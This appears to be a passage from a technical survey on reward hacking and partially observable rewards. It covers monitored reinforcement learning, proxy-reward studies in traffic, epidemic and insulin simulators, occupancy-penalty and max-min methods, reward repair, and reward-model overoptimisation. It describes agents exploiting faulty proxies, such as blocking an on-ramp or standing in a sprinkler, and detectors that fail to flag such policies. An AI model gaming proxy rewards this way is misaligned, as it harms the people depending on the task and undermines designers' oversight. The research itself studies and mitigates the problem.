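An agent that skips the update never changes its initial value estimates for acting unmonitored. If they start low, the agent always asks, but if they start at 1, they look better than anything it has experienced, so it never asks and moves at random.

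The next two treatments keep one value table for environment rewards, which the agent updates only when it sees them, and another for monitor rewards. The joint version picks the action with the highest sum of the two values. Parisi and colleagues show how this can fail, using an agent that can stay where it is, go left for an environment reward of 1, or go right for a monitor reward of 1. Either move ends the episode. Staying has a value of 0.99 in the environment table, because the agent could still go left next, and 0.99 in the monitor table, because it could still go right. The sum is 1.98, even though the agent can collect only one of the two rewards. This beats the 1 from either move, so the agent stays forever and earns nothing.

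The sequential version first chooses the environment action, using only the environment table, and then chooses the monitor action. This works when some policy maximises both the full sum of rewards and the environment reward alone. But in Button, the agent must take a detour to switch the monitor off, and it has no reason to do so if it chooses environment actions from the environment table alone.

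The reward model is the table of average readings described earlier. It supplies an estimate whenever the environment reward is hidden, so the agent can use a single value table for environment and monitor rewards together. Besides the three conditions given earlier, the convergence proof assumes that the agent never stops exploring but follows its value table more and more often, and that its learning rate shrinks suitably. As the averages approach the true mean rewards, the updates approach those of ordinary Q-learning, and the existing proof for that method applies.

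### How much hidden rewards slow learning

Parisi and colleagues also trained an "oracle" agent that always sees the true reward but still loses reward for monitoring. They added three harder tasks. In the first, one of five monitors, chosen at random, is on at each step, and the agent earns a tiny reward for asking the wrong one. In the second, the monitor starts on and at each step has a 20% chance of switching off for good. In the third, a battery powers the monitor for only seven steps, and the agent earns a bonus for finishing with the battery empty. The table gives the average number of steps before an agent settled on the best policy.

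| Task | Oracle | Reward model | Oracle, noisy rewards | Reward model, noisy rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 97 | 160 | 6,700 | 10,800 |
| Penalty | 353 | 445 | 5,700 | 9,800 |
| Button | 612 | 662 | 5,600 | 11,300 |
| Five monitors | 1,568 | 2,146 | 23,100 | 56,300 |
| Limited time | 1,911 | 2,109 | 27,000 | 58,800 |
| Limited battery | 2,157 | 2,252 | 20,200 | 47,300 |

The reward model succeeded in at least 97 of 100 runs on every task. With noisy rewards, it needed 1.6 to 2.4 times as many steps as the oracle, because observing a noisy reward once is not enough to learn its mean. These agents explored by taking random actions, so they wasted many of the steps when the monitor was on.

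### Why optimism fails in the corridor

The usual improvement on random exploration is optimism, in which the agent assigns a high value to anything it has not tried. *Beyond Optimism: Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses the corridor where pressing the button carries a penalty to show how optimism fails. The agent starts just to the right of the small coin.

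Optimism works well if every reward is visible. The agent takes the small coin, receives less than it expected, lowers its estimate and tries elsewhere until it finds the large one. If the monitor is off, the agent takes the small coin but doesn't see the reward, so its estimate stays high. Its estimate for the large coin is equally high, but the small one is closer, so it goes left again in every episode. By its estimates, pushing the button would only reduce its return, because it already assumes that both coins are excellent.

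A reward model does not solve this problem, because it has no readings to average until the agent pushes the button. Making the other rewards more informative does not help either. Even if every empty cell gives a visible penalty that grows with the distance to the large coin, an optimistic agent still takes the small coin, because doing so ends the penalties sooner.

### Exploring without using the reward

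Directed Exploration-Exploitation, the method that Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling propose, chooses where to explore without using rewards at all. At each step $t$, the agent does the following:

1. It finds the state-action pair $g$ that it has visited least often, breaking ties in a fixed order so that it does not change its target halfway there.
2. It computes $\log t/N(g)$, where $N(g)$ is the number of visits to that pair.
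3. If the result is above a threshold $\bar\beta$, it takes a step towards $g$. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest value in its Q-table.

With a threshold of 1, for example, the agent explores at step 1,000 if it has visited some pair fewer than 7 times, and at step 1,000,000 if it has visited some pair fewer than 14 times. The required number of visits keeps growing, but so slowly that the agent spends less and less of its time exploring.

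To find its way to a target, the agent learns a separate table for each pair $g$:

$$S_g(s,a)=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,\mathbf 1\{(s_k,a_k)=g\}\ \Big|\ s_t=s,\ a_t=a\right].$$

This is the discounted number of future visits to $g$, and maximising it brings the agent to $g$ quickly. The agent learns this number the way it learns ordinary values, with a "reward" of 1 for reaching $g$ and 0 otherwise. The agent always knows whether it has reached $g$, so hidden rewards cannot distort this part of its learning. In the corridor, pushing the button is one of the pairs the agent has to visit, so it eventually sees what both coins are worth.

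Suppose the agent needs at most $\bar D$ steps on average to reach any target from anywhere. The expected number of exploring steps up to time $t$ is then less than

$$|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,\bar D\left(\frac{\log t}{\bar\beta}+1\right),$$

where $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ is the number of state-action pairs. With 100 pairs, journeys of 10 steps and a threshold of 1, this is about 15,000 of the first million steps, or 1.5%. For the first 10,000 steps the bound is about 10,200, so it guarantees nothing that early. The proof also requires that the agent can always get back to every state.

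The researchers tested the directed method against five others, including optimism and bonuses for rarely visited states, in worlds with distractions such as small coins, quicksand and a current that pushes the agent backwards. They tested each world with full visibility or one of five monitors, and ran each method 100 times. Pure optimism worked best when all rewards were visible and nothing was random, but it settled on poor policies even when a monitor hid gains and losses just half the time. Only the directed method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs with every world and monitor.

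### Combining optimism and pessimism

Visiting every pair about equally often is wasteful, and it leaves open what the agent should do about rewards it can never see. Kazemipour and colleagues address both problems with Monitored MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus). The agent plans with rewards and transition probabilities estimated from its experience, and adds a bonus of the form $\beta/\sqrt N$ to anything it has sampled $N$ times.

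The method uses separate bonuses for the environment reward, the monitor reward and the transitions, so seeing a spill penalised once reduces the uncertainty about spills in every monitor state. But if the agent can never see some reward, $N$ stays at zero and the bonus would attract the agent forever. The method therefore assigns the lowest possible reward, $r_{\min}$, to every pair of environment state and action whose reward the agent has not yet seen. To keep this pessimism from taking effect too early, the agent alternates between two kinds of episode.

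In an "optimise" episode, the agent follows the best plan under these mostly optimistic estimates, with pessimism about unseen rewards. In an "observe" episode, it ignores the task and seeks readings it has never had. If it has tried a joint state and action $N$ times and has still never seen the environment reward, the plan gives it credit for

$$1-e^{-b/N},$$

where $b$ sets the level of confidence. This is the highest chance of seeing the reward that is still plausible after $N$ failures. With $b=3$, it falls from 63% after three failures to 5% after 60, so the agent gives up gradually on readings that never come. A further bonus encourages it to try joint states and actions that it has rarely tried.

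Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-optimal return at all but about

$$\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|H}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5\rho}$$

steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. $H$ is the maximum length of an episode and $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing an environment reward. This was the first such bound for monitored MDPs, and it holds whether or not the problem is solvable. The proof also uses a number of observe episodes that grows with $|\mathcal S|^2$, so the true dependence on the number of states may be steeper than the formula suggests.

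The factor $1/\rho$ appears because a reward that shows up with probability $\rho$ takes $1/\rho$ tries to see once, on average. If a monitor works 5% of the time instead of always, the bound is 20 times larger. Kazemipour and colleagues use a simpler bandit problem to show that essentially no algorithm can avoid this factor. The bound is useful for seeing what makes a problem hard, but it is too large for planning a training run, since the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$ alone is ten billion when $\gamma=0.99$.

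### Results on the benchmarks

The main test uses the gold, snake and treasure from the earlier example in a grid called Bottleneck. Some cells have a true reward of −10 that the agent can never see, and a button controls whether it sees the other rewards. Monitored MBIE-EB learned to avoid these cells and reach the treasure. Directed Exploration-Exploitation kept visiting them because it started with random guesses about their rewards and never saw the true values to correct those guesses.

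The result of that comparison depends as much on the starting guesses as on exploration. Kazemipour and colleagues note that the directed method would also converge to the cautious policy eventually if its guesses started low. Their method's advantage in River Swim, where a current pushes the agent away from the larger reward, is better evidence of efficient exploration, because every reward there is visible.

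In a harder version of Bottleneck, the monitor, when on, showed the reward only 5% of the time. Monitored MBIE-EB still found the minimax-optimal policy, though much more slowly. When the researchers told the agent in advance how the monitor worked, it needed 30% fewer steps on average. A designer who installed the cameras could often supply that information.

Monitored MBIE-EB did better than the directed method on 43 of 48 combinations of world and monitor from the earlier paper, and about equally well on the other five. However, Kazemipour and colleagues tuned the strength of the bonuses by hand for each world. Such tuning normally requires scoring the resulting policies on the true reward, which a designer may be unable to do when that reward is hidden.

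### From tables to neural networks

Tables cannot store a value for every state in a larger world, and an agent using them cannot apply what it learned in one state to another. In work that first appeared in 2025, Mohammedalamen and Bowling replace tables with neural networks that estimate rewards and values. Their robot waters eight plants in a 10-by-10 room, a world with more than $10^{21}$ possible states. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one, and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor.

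In the first test, the robot could ask to see a reward, at a penalty of 0.2. A robot with a reward model learned to water well, stopped asking and came close to the best possible return. A robot that counted unseen rewards as zero always asked, and one that skipped updates when the reward was unseen asked only when it watered a plant. In the 3-by-3 grid, the robot that counted unseen rewards as zero asked selectively, while the one that skipped updates asked constantly. Both shortcuts performed poorly in both settings.

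The half-room test described earlier showed that the robot could apply what it had learned to plants whose rewards it never saw. Mohammedalamen and Bowling measure this by dividing the reward model's mean squared error where rewards are hidden by its error where they are visible. The ratio was 1.004, so the model's predictions were about equally accurate in both halves.

In the version with cacti, which the robot watered about as often as the plants, the ratio rose to about two billion. This exaggerates how much worse the behaviour was, because the ratio can rise without any change in how the robot treats a cactus. If the error on hidden rewards stays at 0.2 while the error on visible ones falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the ratio rises from 20 to 2,000. The estimate also varied enormously between runs. More clearly, the model became very accurate on everything the researchers could have checked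 with the monitor but remained wrong about cacti.

In a final test, the researchers checked whether caution would help with unfamiliar plants. The robot saw the rewards for ordinary plants and cacti in one half of the room, and the other half also contained new types of plant. The researchers trained 500 reward models from different starting points and applied the graded caution described earlier, drawing ten models at a time. The table shows how often per episode the robot watered ordinary plants in the monitored half and the new type it watered most.

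| Basis for planning | Ordinary plants | New type |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 3.28 | 4.01 |
| Average of all ten | 4.78 | 1.23 |
| Average of the worst five | 4.27 | 0.82 |
| Worst one | 4.22 | 0.75 |

With one reward model, the robot watered the new type more often than ordinary plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest this was because the new type's numerical code was the exact opposite of the code for a cactus. Most of the improvement came from averaging several models, and pessimism added a smaller reduction. The figure of 4.01 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 8.02.

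This caution depends on the models' predictions differing for unfamiliar things. If every model had made the same mistake about the new plant, even the lowest of the ten predictions would have favoured watering it. The test measured how often the robot watered, which shows that it became more cautious but not how much true reward this kept the robot from losing.

In the 2025 version of the paper, Mohammedalamen and Bowling also report that performance in the first test fell after about six million training steps and that the robot began asking for monitoring again. They suspect that the networks had lost some of their ability to adapt, but they had not tested this.

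### Harm during training and false readings

All the grid results come from test episodes in which the agent stops exploring and follows its current best policy, so the scores leave out anything that went wrong during training. Those mistakes could matter a great deal outside a grid. Directed Exploration-Exploitation has to try every action in every state, including the ones that give −10. With a threshold of 1, the agent would visit a single such cell with five actions about 70 times in a million steps, for a total reward of −700. A household robot exploring this way could repeat a damaging mistake, such as flooding the kitchen, 70 times, whereas a simulated agent simply starts the next episode.

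The experiments also give every agent a truthful monitor. None of these algorithms checks a reading against another source, so a reward model would store the false reading from the shower like any other. Mohammedalamen and Bowling leave noisy and adversarial rewards to future work.

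## Experiments in simulators where the true reward is known

In a simulator of highway traffic or an epidemic, researchers can train a policy on a proxy reward and score it by a true reward hidden from the agent. If the proxy score rises while the true score falls, they have observed reward hacking directly. They can do this without knowing the best policy, which they can compute exactly in a grid of nine cells but not in these simulators.

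### More capable agents with lower true rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* was an early systematic study of this kind. It used four environments:

- **Traffic.** Simulated people drive most of the cars, and the agent controls the acceleration of a few autonomous ones. Cars either join a highway from an on-ramp or pass through a bottleneck.
- **Epidemic.** Each day, the agent raises, lowers or keeps the level of COVID-19 restrictions in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. It sees test results but not the true number of infections.
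- **Glucose.** Every five minutes, the agent chooses an insulin dose for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.
- **Riverraid.** The agent flies a plane in an Atari game.

The researchers wrote nine faulty proxies. Some measured the right things but weighted them wrongly (misweighting), some used a different quantity to capture the same concept (ontological), and others measured the right thing over too small an area (scope). They then trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest being 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, depending on the environment.

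| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalises acceleration too little | misweighting | no |
| Traffic | penalises lane changes too little | misweighting | yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | uses average speed instead of commute time | ontological | yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | measures speed only near the merge | scope | yes, suddenly |
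| Epidemic | gives health too little weight | misweighting | no |
| Epidemic | ignores political cost | ontological | yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | gives smooth movement too little weight | misweighting | no |
| Riverraid | penalises shooting | ontological | no |
| Glucose | uses health risk instead of cost | ontological | yes, gradually |

Five of the nine proxies led to hacking, but the researchers designed these proxies to be faulty, so this rate is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

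In the on-ramp simulation, the true reward dropped suddenly as the networks got larger. Smaller networks let the autonomous cars merge, which slowed the highway slightly, while larger ones stopped the cars on the ramp. If 18 of 20 cars drive at 30 metres per second and two stand still, the average speed is 27, compared with 25 if all of them merge and drive at 25. The proxy, average speed, therefore favours blocking the ramp, although the people stuck there never finish their commute. Testing only the smaller networks would have given little warning of this.

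In the glucose task, the true reward was the patient's expected cost and the proxy was a measure of health risk. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The researchers priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units. At those prices, the safer treatment was too expensive. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulator with health as the true reward and cost as the proxy. The two goals conflict in this simulator, so which behaviour counts as reward hacking depends on which goal the researchers choose as the true reward.

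Network size is only a rough measure of how hard an agent optimises, so the researchers also varied other factors. In Riverraid, longer training on the smooth-movement proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it, even though larger networks had caused no harm with that proxy, so a proxy that seems safe in one such test may still fail another. Finer control of the cars' acceleration and more testing for infections also lowered the true reward, but the proxy score hardly changed in either case, so these results are weaker evidence that the agents were optimising the proxy harder.

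In most of the cases the researchers examined, the proxy and true rewards had a clear positive correlation across 30 runs of a policy, yet hacking still occurred. Checking beforehand that the two rewards agreed would therefore not have been enough to rule it out. Only the proxy that replaced commute time with average speed at the merge was negatively correlated with the true reward.

The researchers also tested whether a program could detect a bad policy without access to the true reward. Each detector compared the policy's action probabilities with those of a trusted policy of moderate quality. The researchers scored detectors by how often they ranked a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. On the epidemic task, a detector that averaged one measure of distance over time scored 45%, while one that used the range of a different distance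 measure scored 88%. On the traffic task with the scope fault, the first scored 75% and the second 57%. Neither was reliable across both tasks, and a designer would not know in advance which to use.

### Hacking relative to a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues use a trusted policy to define hacking itself. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward under behaviour they can picture, such as ordinary human driving. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ represents that behaviour. Let $Z$ and $\tilde Z$ be the true and proxy rewards after subtracting their means under the reference policy and dividing by their standard deviations, $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$. The proxy is $r$-correlated if

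$$\mathbb E_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[\tilde Z\,Z\big]=r>0,$$

where $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is the occupancy measure of the reference policy. Hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for such a proxy does worse than the reference policy:

$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R).$$

Skalse and colleagues' stricter definition covers every pair of policies, while the new one compares only the optimised policy with the reference policy. The new definition also excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the negative of the true reward.

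The definition is also lenient because a policy that achieves a small fraction of the possible true reward is not hacking as long as it beats the reference policy. The same proxy can therefore be hackable relative to a good reference policy but not a poor one.

Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators, and in a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. In each environment, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but optimising the proxy alone pushed the true reward below what the reference policy achieved.

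The later study found a positive correlation for the merge, where the earlier study had found a negative one. The two results are compatible because the correlation between two rewards depends on the behaviour that produced the data as well as on the rewards themselves. The earlier study compared whole runs of agents trained on the proxy, while the later one compared individual moments of human-like driving.

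### Deriving the occupancy penalty

The correlation gives no information about places the reference policy never visits, so a guarantee has to depend on how much the new policy's visits differ from the reference policy's. The chi-squared distance measures this difference:

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}.$$

Suppose the reference policy spends 90% of its time in the kitchen and 10% in the hall. A policy that splits its time equally between the two rooms is at a distance of 0.16/0.9 + 0.16/0.1, or about 1.8, from the reference policy. If the reference policy spent only 1% of its time in the hall, the distance would be about 24. If it never went there, the distance would be infinite.

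Let $\tilde\Delta$ and $\Delta$ be the averages of $\tilde Z$ and $Z$ under the new policy. They are its gains over the reference policy in proxy and true reward, in standard deviations. The derivation looks at the quantity $\tilde Z-rZ$. Under the reference policy it has a mean of zero and a variance of

$$1-2r\cdot r+r^2=1-r^2.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy cannot shift the average of any quantity by more than its standard deviation under the reference policy times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. So $\tilde\Delta-r\Delta$ is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, and rearranging gives

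$$\Delta\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\tilde\Delta-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The designer cannot maximise $\Delta$ without the true reward, but can maximise the right-hand side. This amounts to maximising

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

A better proxy needs a weaker penalty. The factor $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ falls from about 0.95 at a correlation of 0.3 to about 0.44 at 0.9. Quantilisation and early stopping also limit optimisation, but this method does so by penalising the agent for going where the reference policy rarely goes.

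In a large simulator nobody can calculate occupancy measures directly. The algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), therefore trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the current policy's state-action pairs from the reference policy's. Its output $d(s,a)$ estimates the logarithm of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}}$. The agent then trains on

$$\tilde R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\,e^{d(s,a)}.$$

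If the agent visits a pair ten times as often as the reference policy does, the deduction is ten times as large as for a pair both visit equally often. The algorithm alternates between updating the policy and the discriminator.

### Results against penalties on action probabilities

Developers of language models usually penalise changes in action probabilities instead. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot trained on single responses, because each response is treated as one step. Over many steps, though, small changes in action probabilities can add up. Suppose the reference policy has a 0.1% chance per step of entering a cellar it cannot leave, and a new policy has a 2% chance. The action probabilities are close, but the chance of ending up in the cellar within 100 steps rises from about 10% to 87%.

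Similarly, in the glucose simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step to save money let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove more generally that, for any correlation below 1 and nearly any penalty on action probabilities, there is a problem in which some policy improves the penalised score yet earns less true reward than the reference policy.

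Their experiments compared both approaches. The table gives the median true reward over five runs for the best variant and strength of each penalty type. Higher numbers are better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
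| Penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse caused by optimising the proxy alone, but in the epidemic and glucose simulators the penalty on action probabilities did essentially no better than the reference policy. The occupancy penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and the policy trained on the true reward in the traffic and glucose simulators, but only about 21% in the epidemic simulator. In the tomato grid, the occupancy penalty beat training on the true reward, which means that training on the true reward cannot have found the best policy there.

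The full results are more mixed than the occupancy row shows. In traffic, a chi-squared penalty on states alone reached −2.18, worse than either penalty on action probabilities. A variant based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which penalises rare states less severely, had a median of −1.34 but a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one run must have performed very badly. In the epidemic, penalties on states alone did best.

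Laidlaw and colleagues also used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, which a designer could not do if that reward were hidden. This matters less if many strengths work, and occupancy penalties performed well over a wider range of strengths than penalties on action probabilities did.

The bound can fail to guarantee an improvement even when one is possible. For any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, the researchers construct a problem in which some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards, but the right-hand side of the bound is not positive for any policy. A designer who relied on the bound would then have no reason to move away from the reference policy.

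### Assuming the worst true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same correlation but use a max-min method. They look for the policy that performs best when each policy is judged by the true reward that is worst for it.

One can find the worst case by splitting the true reward into two parts. Any standardised reward with correlation $r$ has the form

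$$Z=r\tilde Z+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;W,$$

where $W$ has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy and is uncorrelated with the proxy. An adversary choosing $W$ would make it low wherever the new policy goes more often than the reference policy. But $W$ cannot follow the proxy, so the adversary cannot exploit the part of the change in visits that does. That part accounts for $\tilde\Delta^2$ of the chi-squared distance, which leaves

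$$\Delta\ \ge\ r\tilde\Delta-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\tilde\Delta^2}.$$

For a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the guarantee is $0.8-0.6\sqrt{\chi^2-1}$.

| Chi-squared distance | Max-min guarantee | ORPO guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| 2 | +0.20 | +0.19 |
| 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.40 | −0.43 |

At a distance of 2, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.2 standard deviations. At a distance of 5, with the same proxy gain, it may have risen, or it may have fallen by as much as 0.4 standard deviations.

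When the proxy gain is positive, the two guarantees reach zero at the same distance, $\tilde\Delta^2/(1-r^2)$, so both guarantee improvement for the same policies. The max-min guarantee is exact, because some true reward with the assumed correlation attains it. Maximising it during training can lead the agent to a different policy than maximising the other would.

Neither guarantee applies if the new policy goes anywhere the reference policy never does. The correlation puts no limit on the true reward there, so the worst case is arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the original version of ORPO visited such places because its discriminator had received too few updates to detect them. More discriminator training greatly reduced these visits and improved the worst-case results.

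The researchers tested the max-min method in the environments that Laidlaw and colleagues had used. It had the best expected worst-case return, which is unsurprising because the method optimises for it, and its true rewards were competitive with ORPO's. The scores, including the worst-case ones, leave out runs that reached places the reference policy never visited, where the method guarantees nothing. The researchers report separately how often policies went there.

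A broader test supports the method more strongly. In the traffic and epidemic simulators, the researchers scored each policy on 1,000 randomly drawn true rewards at each of several correlations. Over a wide range of correlations, the max-min policy had the highest average reward and the lowest variance.

Another version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time, acceleration and the distance between cars. The adversary can change only the weights, and a designer can read those weights to see which features the policy neglects. This version did best when the list of features was right but lost much of its advantage when the true reward included features missing from training.

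Every version needs a value for $r$, and measuring it requires some access to the true reward. Liu and colleagues searched over several values and chose 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the epidemic and 0.9 for glucose, but say there is no principled way to set the value. A wrong value can undo the guarantee. If the correlation in the example were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the guarantee at a distance of 2 would be about −0.37 instead of +0.2.

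### Repairing the proxy with comparisons

These methods leave the proxy's errors in place and limit the damage. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, correct the proxy using comparisons between runs. After round $t$, the agent's reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ becomes

$$\hat R_{t+1}(s,a,s')=\tilde R(s,a,s')+c_t(s,a,s'),$$

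where the correction $c_t$ is a neural network. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent trains a policy on the current version of the reward.
2. An evaluator compares runs of this policy with runs of the reference policy.
3. The method fits a new correction to all the comparisons so far.

When the proxy ranks two runs incorrectly, the correction could either raise the better one or lower the worse one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering, since hacking usually exploits behaviour that the proxy overrates. They fit the correction by minimising

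$$L_{\text{pref}}+\frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[c(\tau_1)^2+c(\tau_2)^2\big]+\frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}c(\tau_{\text{better}})^2.$$

$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual loss for fitting comparisons, and $c(\tau)$ is the discounted sum of corrections along run $\tau$. $D^+$ contains the pairs that the original proxy ranks correctly, so the second term discourages changes to either run. $D^-$ contains the other pairs, and the third term discourages changes to the better run, so the correction can still lower the worse run's return. Both weights shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate.

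Suppose a proxy values the attic at 4, the study at 3, the kitchen at 2 and the hall at 1, and the reference policy always chooses the kitchen. The robot first goes to the attic. The evaluator prefers the kitchen, so the correction lowers the attic's value below 2 and the robot moves to the study. If the study is truly the best room, one comparison was enough to fix the proxy. But if the hall is best and the study second, the evaluator and the proxy both prefer the study to the kitchen, so there is no further correction and the robot stays in the study without ever trying the hall.

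Once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is provably at least as good as the reference policy if the comparisons are error-free and cover every possible run of both policies.

### How many comparisons the repair needs

A program generated the comparisons from the true reward, with some random errors. Each round used 361 comparisons in the tomato grid and traffic simulators, 1,521 in the glucose simulator and 6,241 in the epidemic simulator. A person who spent one minute on each comparison would need about 208 hours to complete two rounds for the epidemic simulator.

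The main alternative learned a reward from scratch. It trained several reward models and requested comparisons where their predictions varied most, using a pool of trajectories that included some from the reference policy. After two rounds, repair was well ahead in the tomato grid, glucose and epidemic environments, and about level in traffic. By the last round, repair matched or beat every alternative in all four environments. With nine runs per method, repair was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round in every environment except traffic, and no alternative was significantly better than repair in any round once comparisons had begun.

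The tomato grid shows how learning from scratch can fail. After 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward credited the robot each time it entered a cell with a tomato, because runs that visited more tomatoes had always won their comparisons. The trained robot therefore stayed at one tomato, although the true reward counts only the first visit.

The choice of runs to compare also matters. Another method learned a correction but took runs only from its own policy. In all of these runs the agent headed for the sprinkler, so it learned from the comparisons to value the tomatoes along the way and never explored the rest of the grid. Repair with the standard loss also failed, by overvaluing the three tomatoes that the reference policy waters.

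Repair also beat training on the original proxy with an ORPO-style penalty, even though the researchers used the true reward to choose the best penalty. However, repair had extra information, because it learned from hundreds or thousands of comparisons. Most of the reference policies were also deliberately weak, and in traffic and glucose they imitated a handful of demonstrations. Staying close to a weak policy limits how well an agent can do. Repair needs the reference policy only as a contrast, and it worked about as well with a randomly initialised one.

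Repair needs a proxy that contains some information about the goal. In the tomato grid, when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the proxy with a random neural network, repair did not reach near-optimal performance. Results also worsened when they made the comparisons noisier, so that a pair the evaluator would have judged correctly 90% of the time was judged correctly only 75% of the time.

The simulated evaluator also judged runs by the true reward of everything that happened, with only random errors. A person who sees only a log, like the evaluator in the CUDA example, could consistently prefer the wrong run, and the method would then correct the proxy in the wrong direction.

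The researchers also trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than they had trained policies during the repair. The true reward held steady or improved in the traffic and epidemic simulators, but eventually fell in the glucose simulator. They therefore recommend training a new policy for only as long as the policies used in the repair.

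## Experiments with language models trained on imperfect scores

Unlike commute times in a traffic simulator, the quality of a written answer can't be calculated with a formula. Researchers who study language models therefore mainly either treat a large reward model's scores as the true reward, or choose tasks with an exact checker and hide its results during training.

### A large reward model in place of the truth

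In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the score from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model's answers for the proxy score and tracked the gold score.

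The researchers optimised the proxy score in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning trains the model to raise that score. For both methods, they measured the distance $d$ from the starting model as the square root of the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of answers before and after optimisation. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers.

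The gold score rose and then fell. These curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first and $\beta$ sets how soon it turns down, and both depend on the proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the peak would be at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 answers to reach. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

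Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy models of every size did little better than chance. The size of the model being optimised mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend. In the traffic simulator, by contrast, larger networks did worse on the true reward with some proxies.

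Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold score to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score rises on average by half as much as the proxy score. More optimisation then wastes effort but does not lower the gold score.

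Penalising KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. The experiment also leaves out errors in human judgement, such as a preference for answers that only look right.

### How far to optimise for a given amount of data

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the average gain in true reward is at most

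$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

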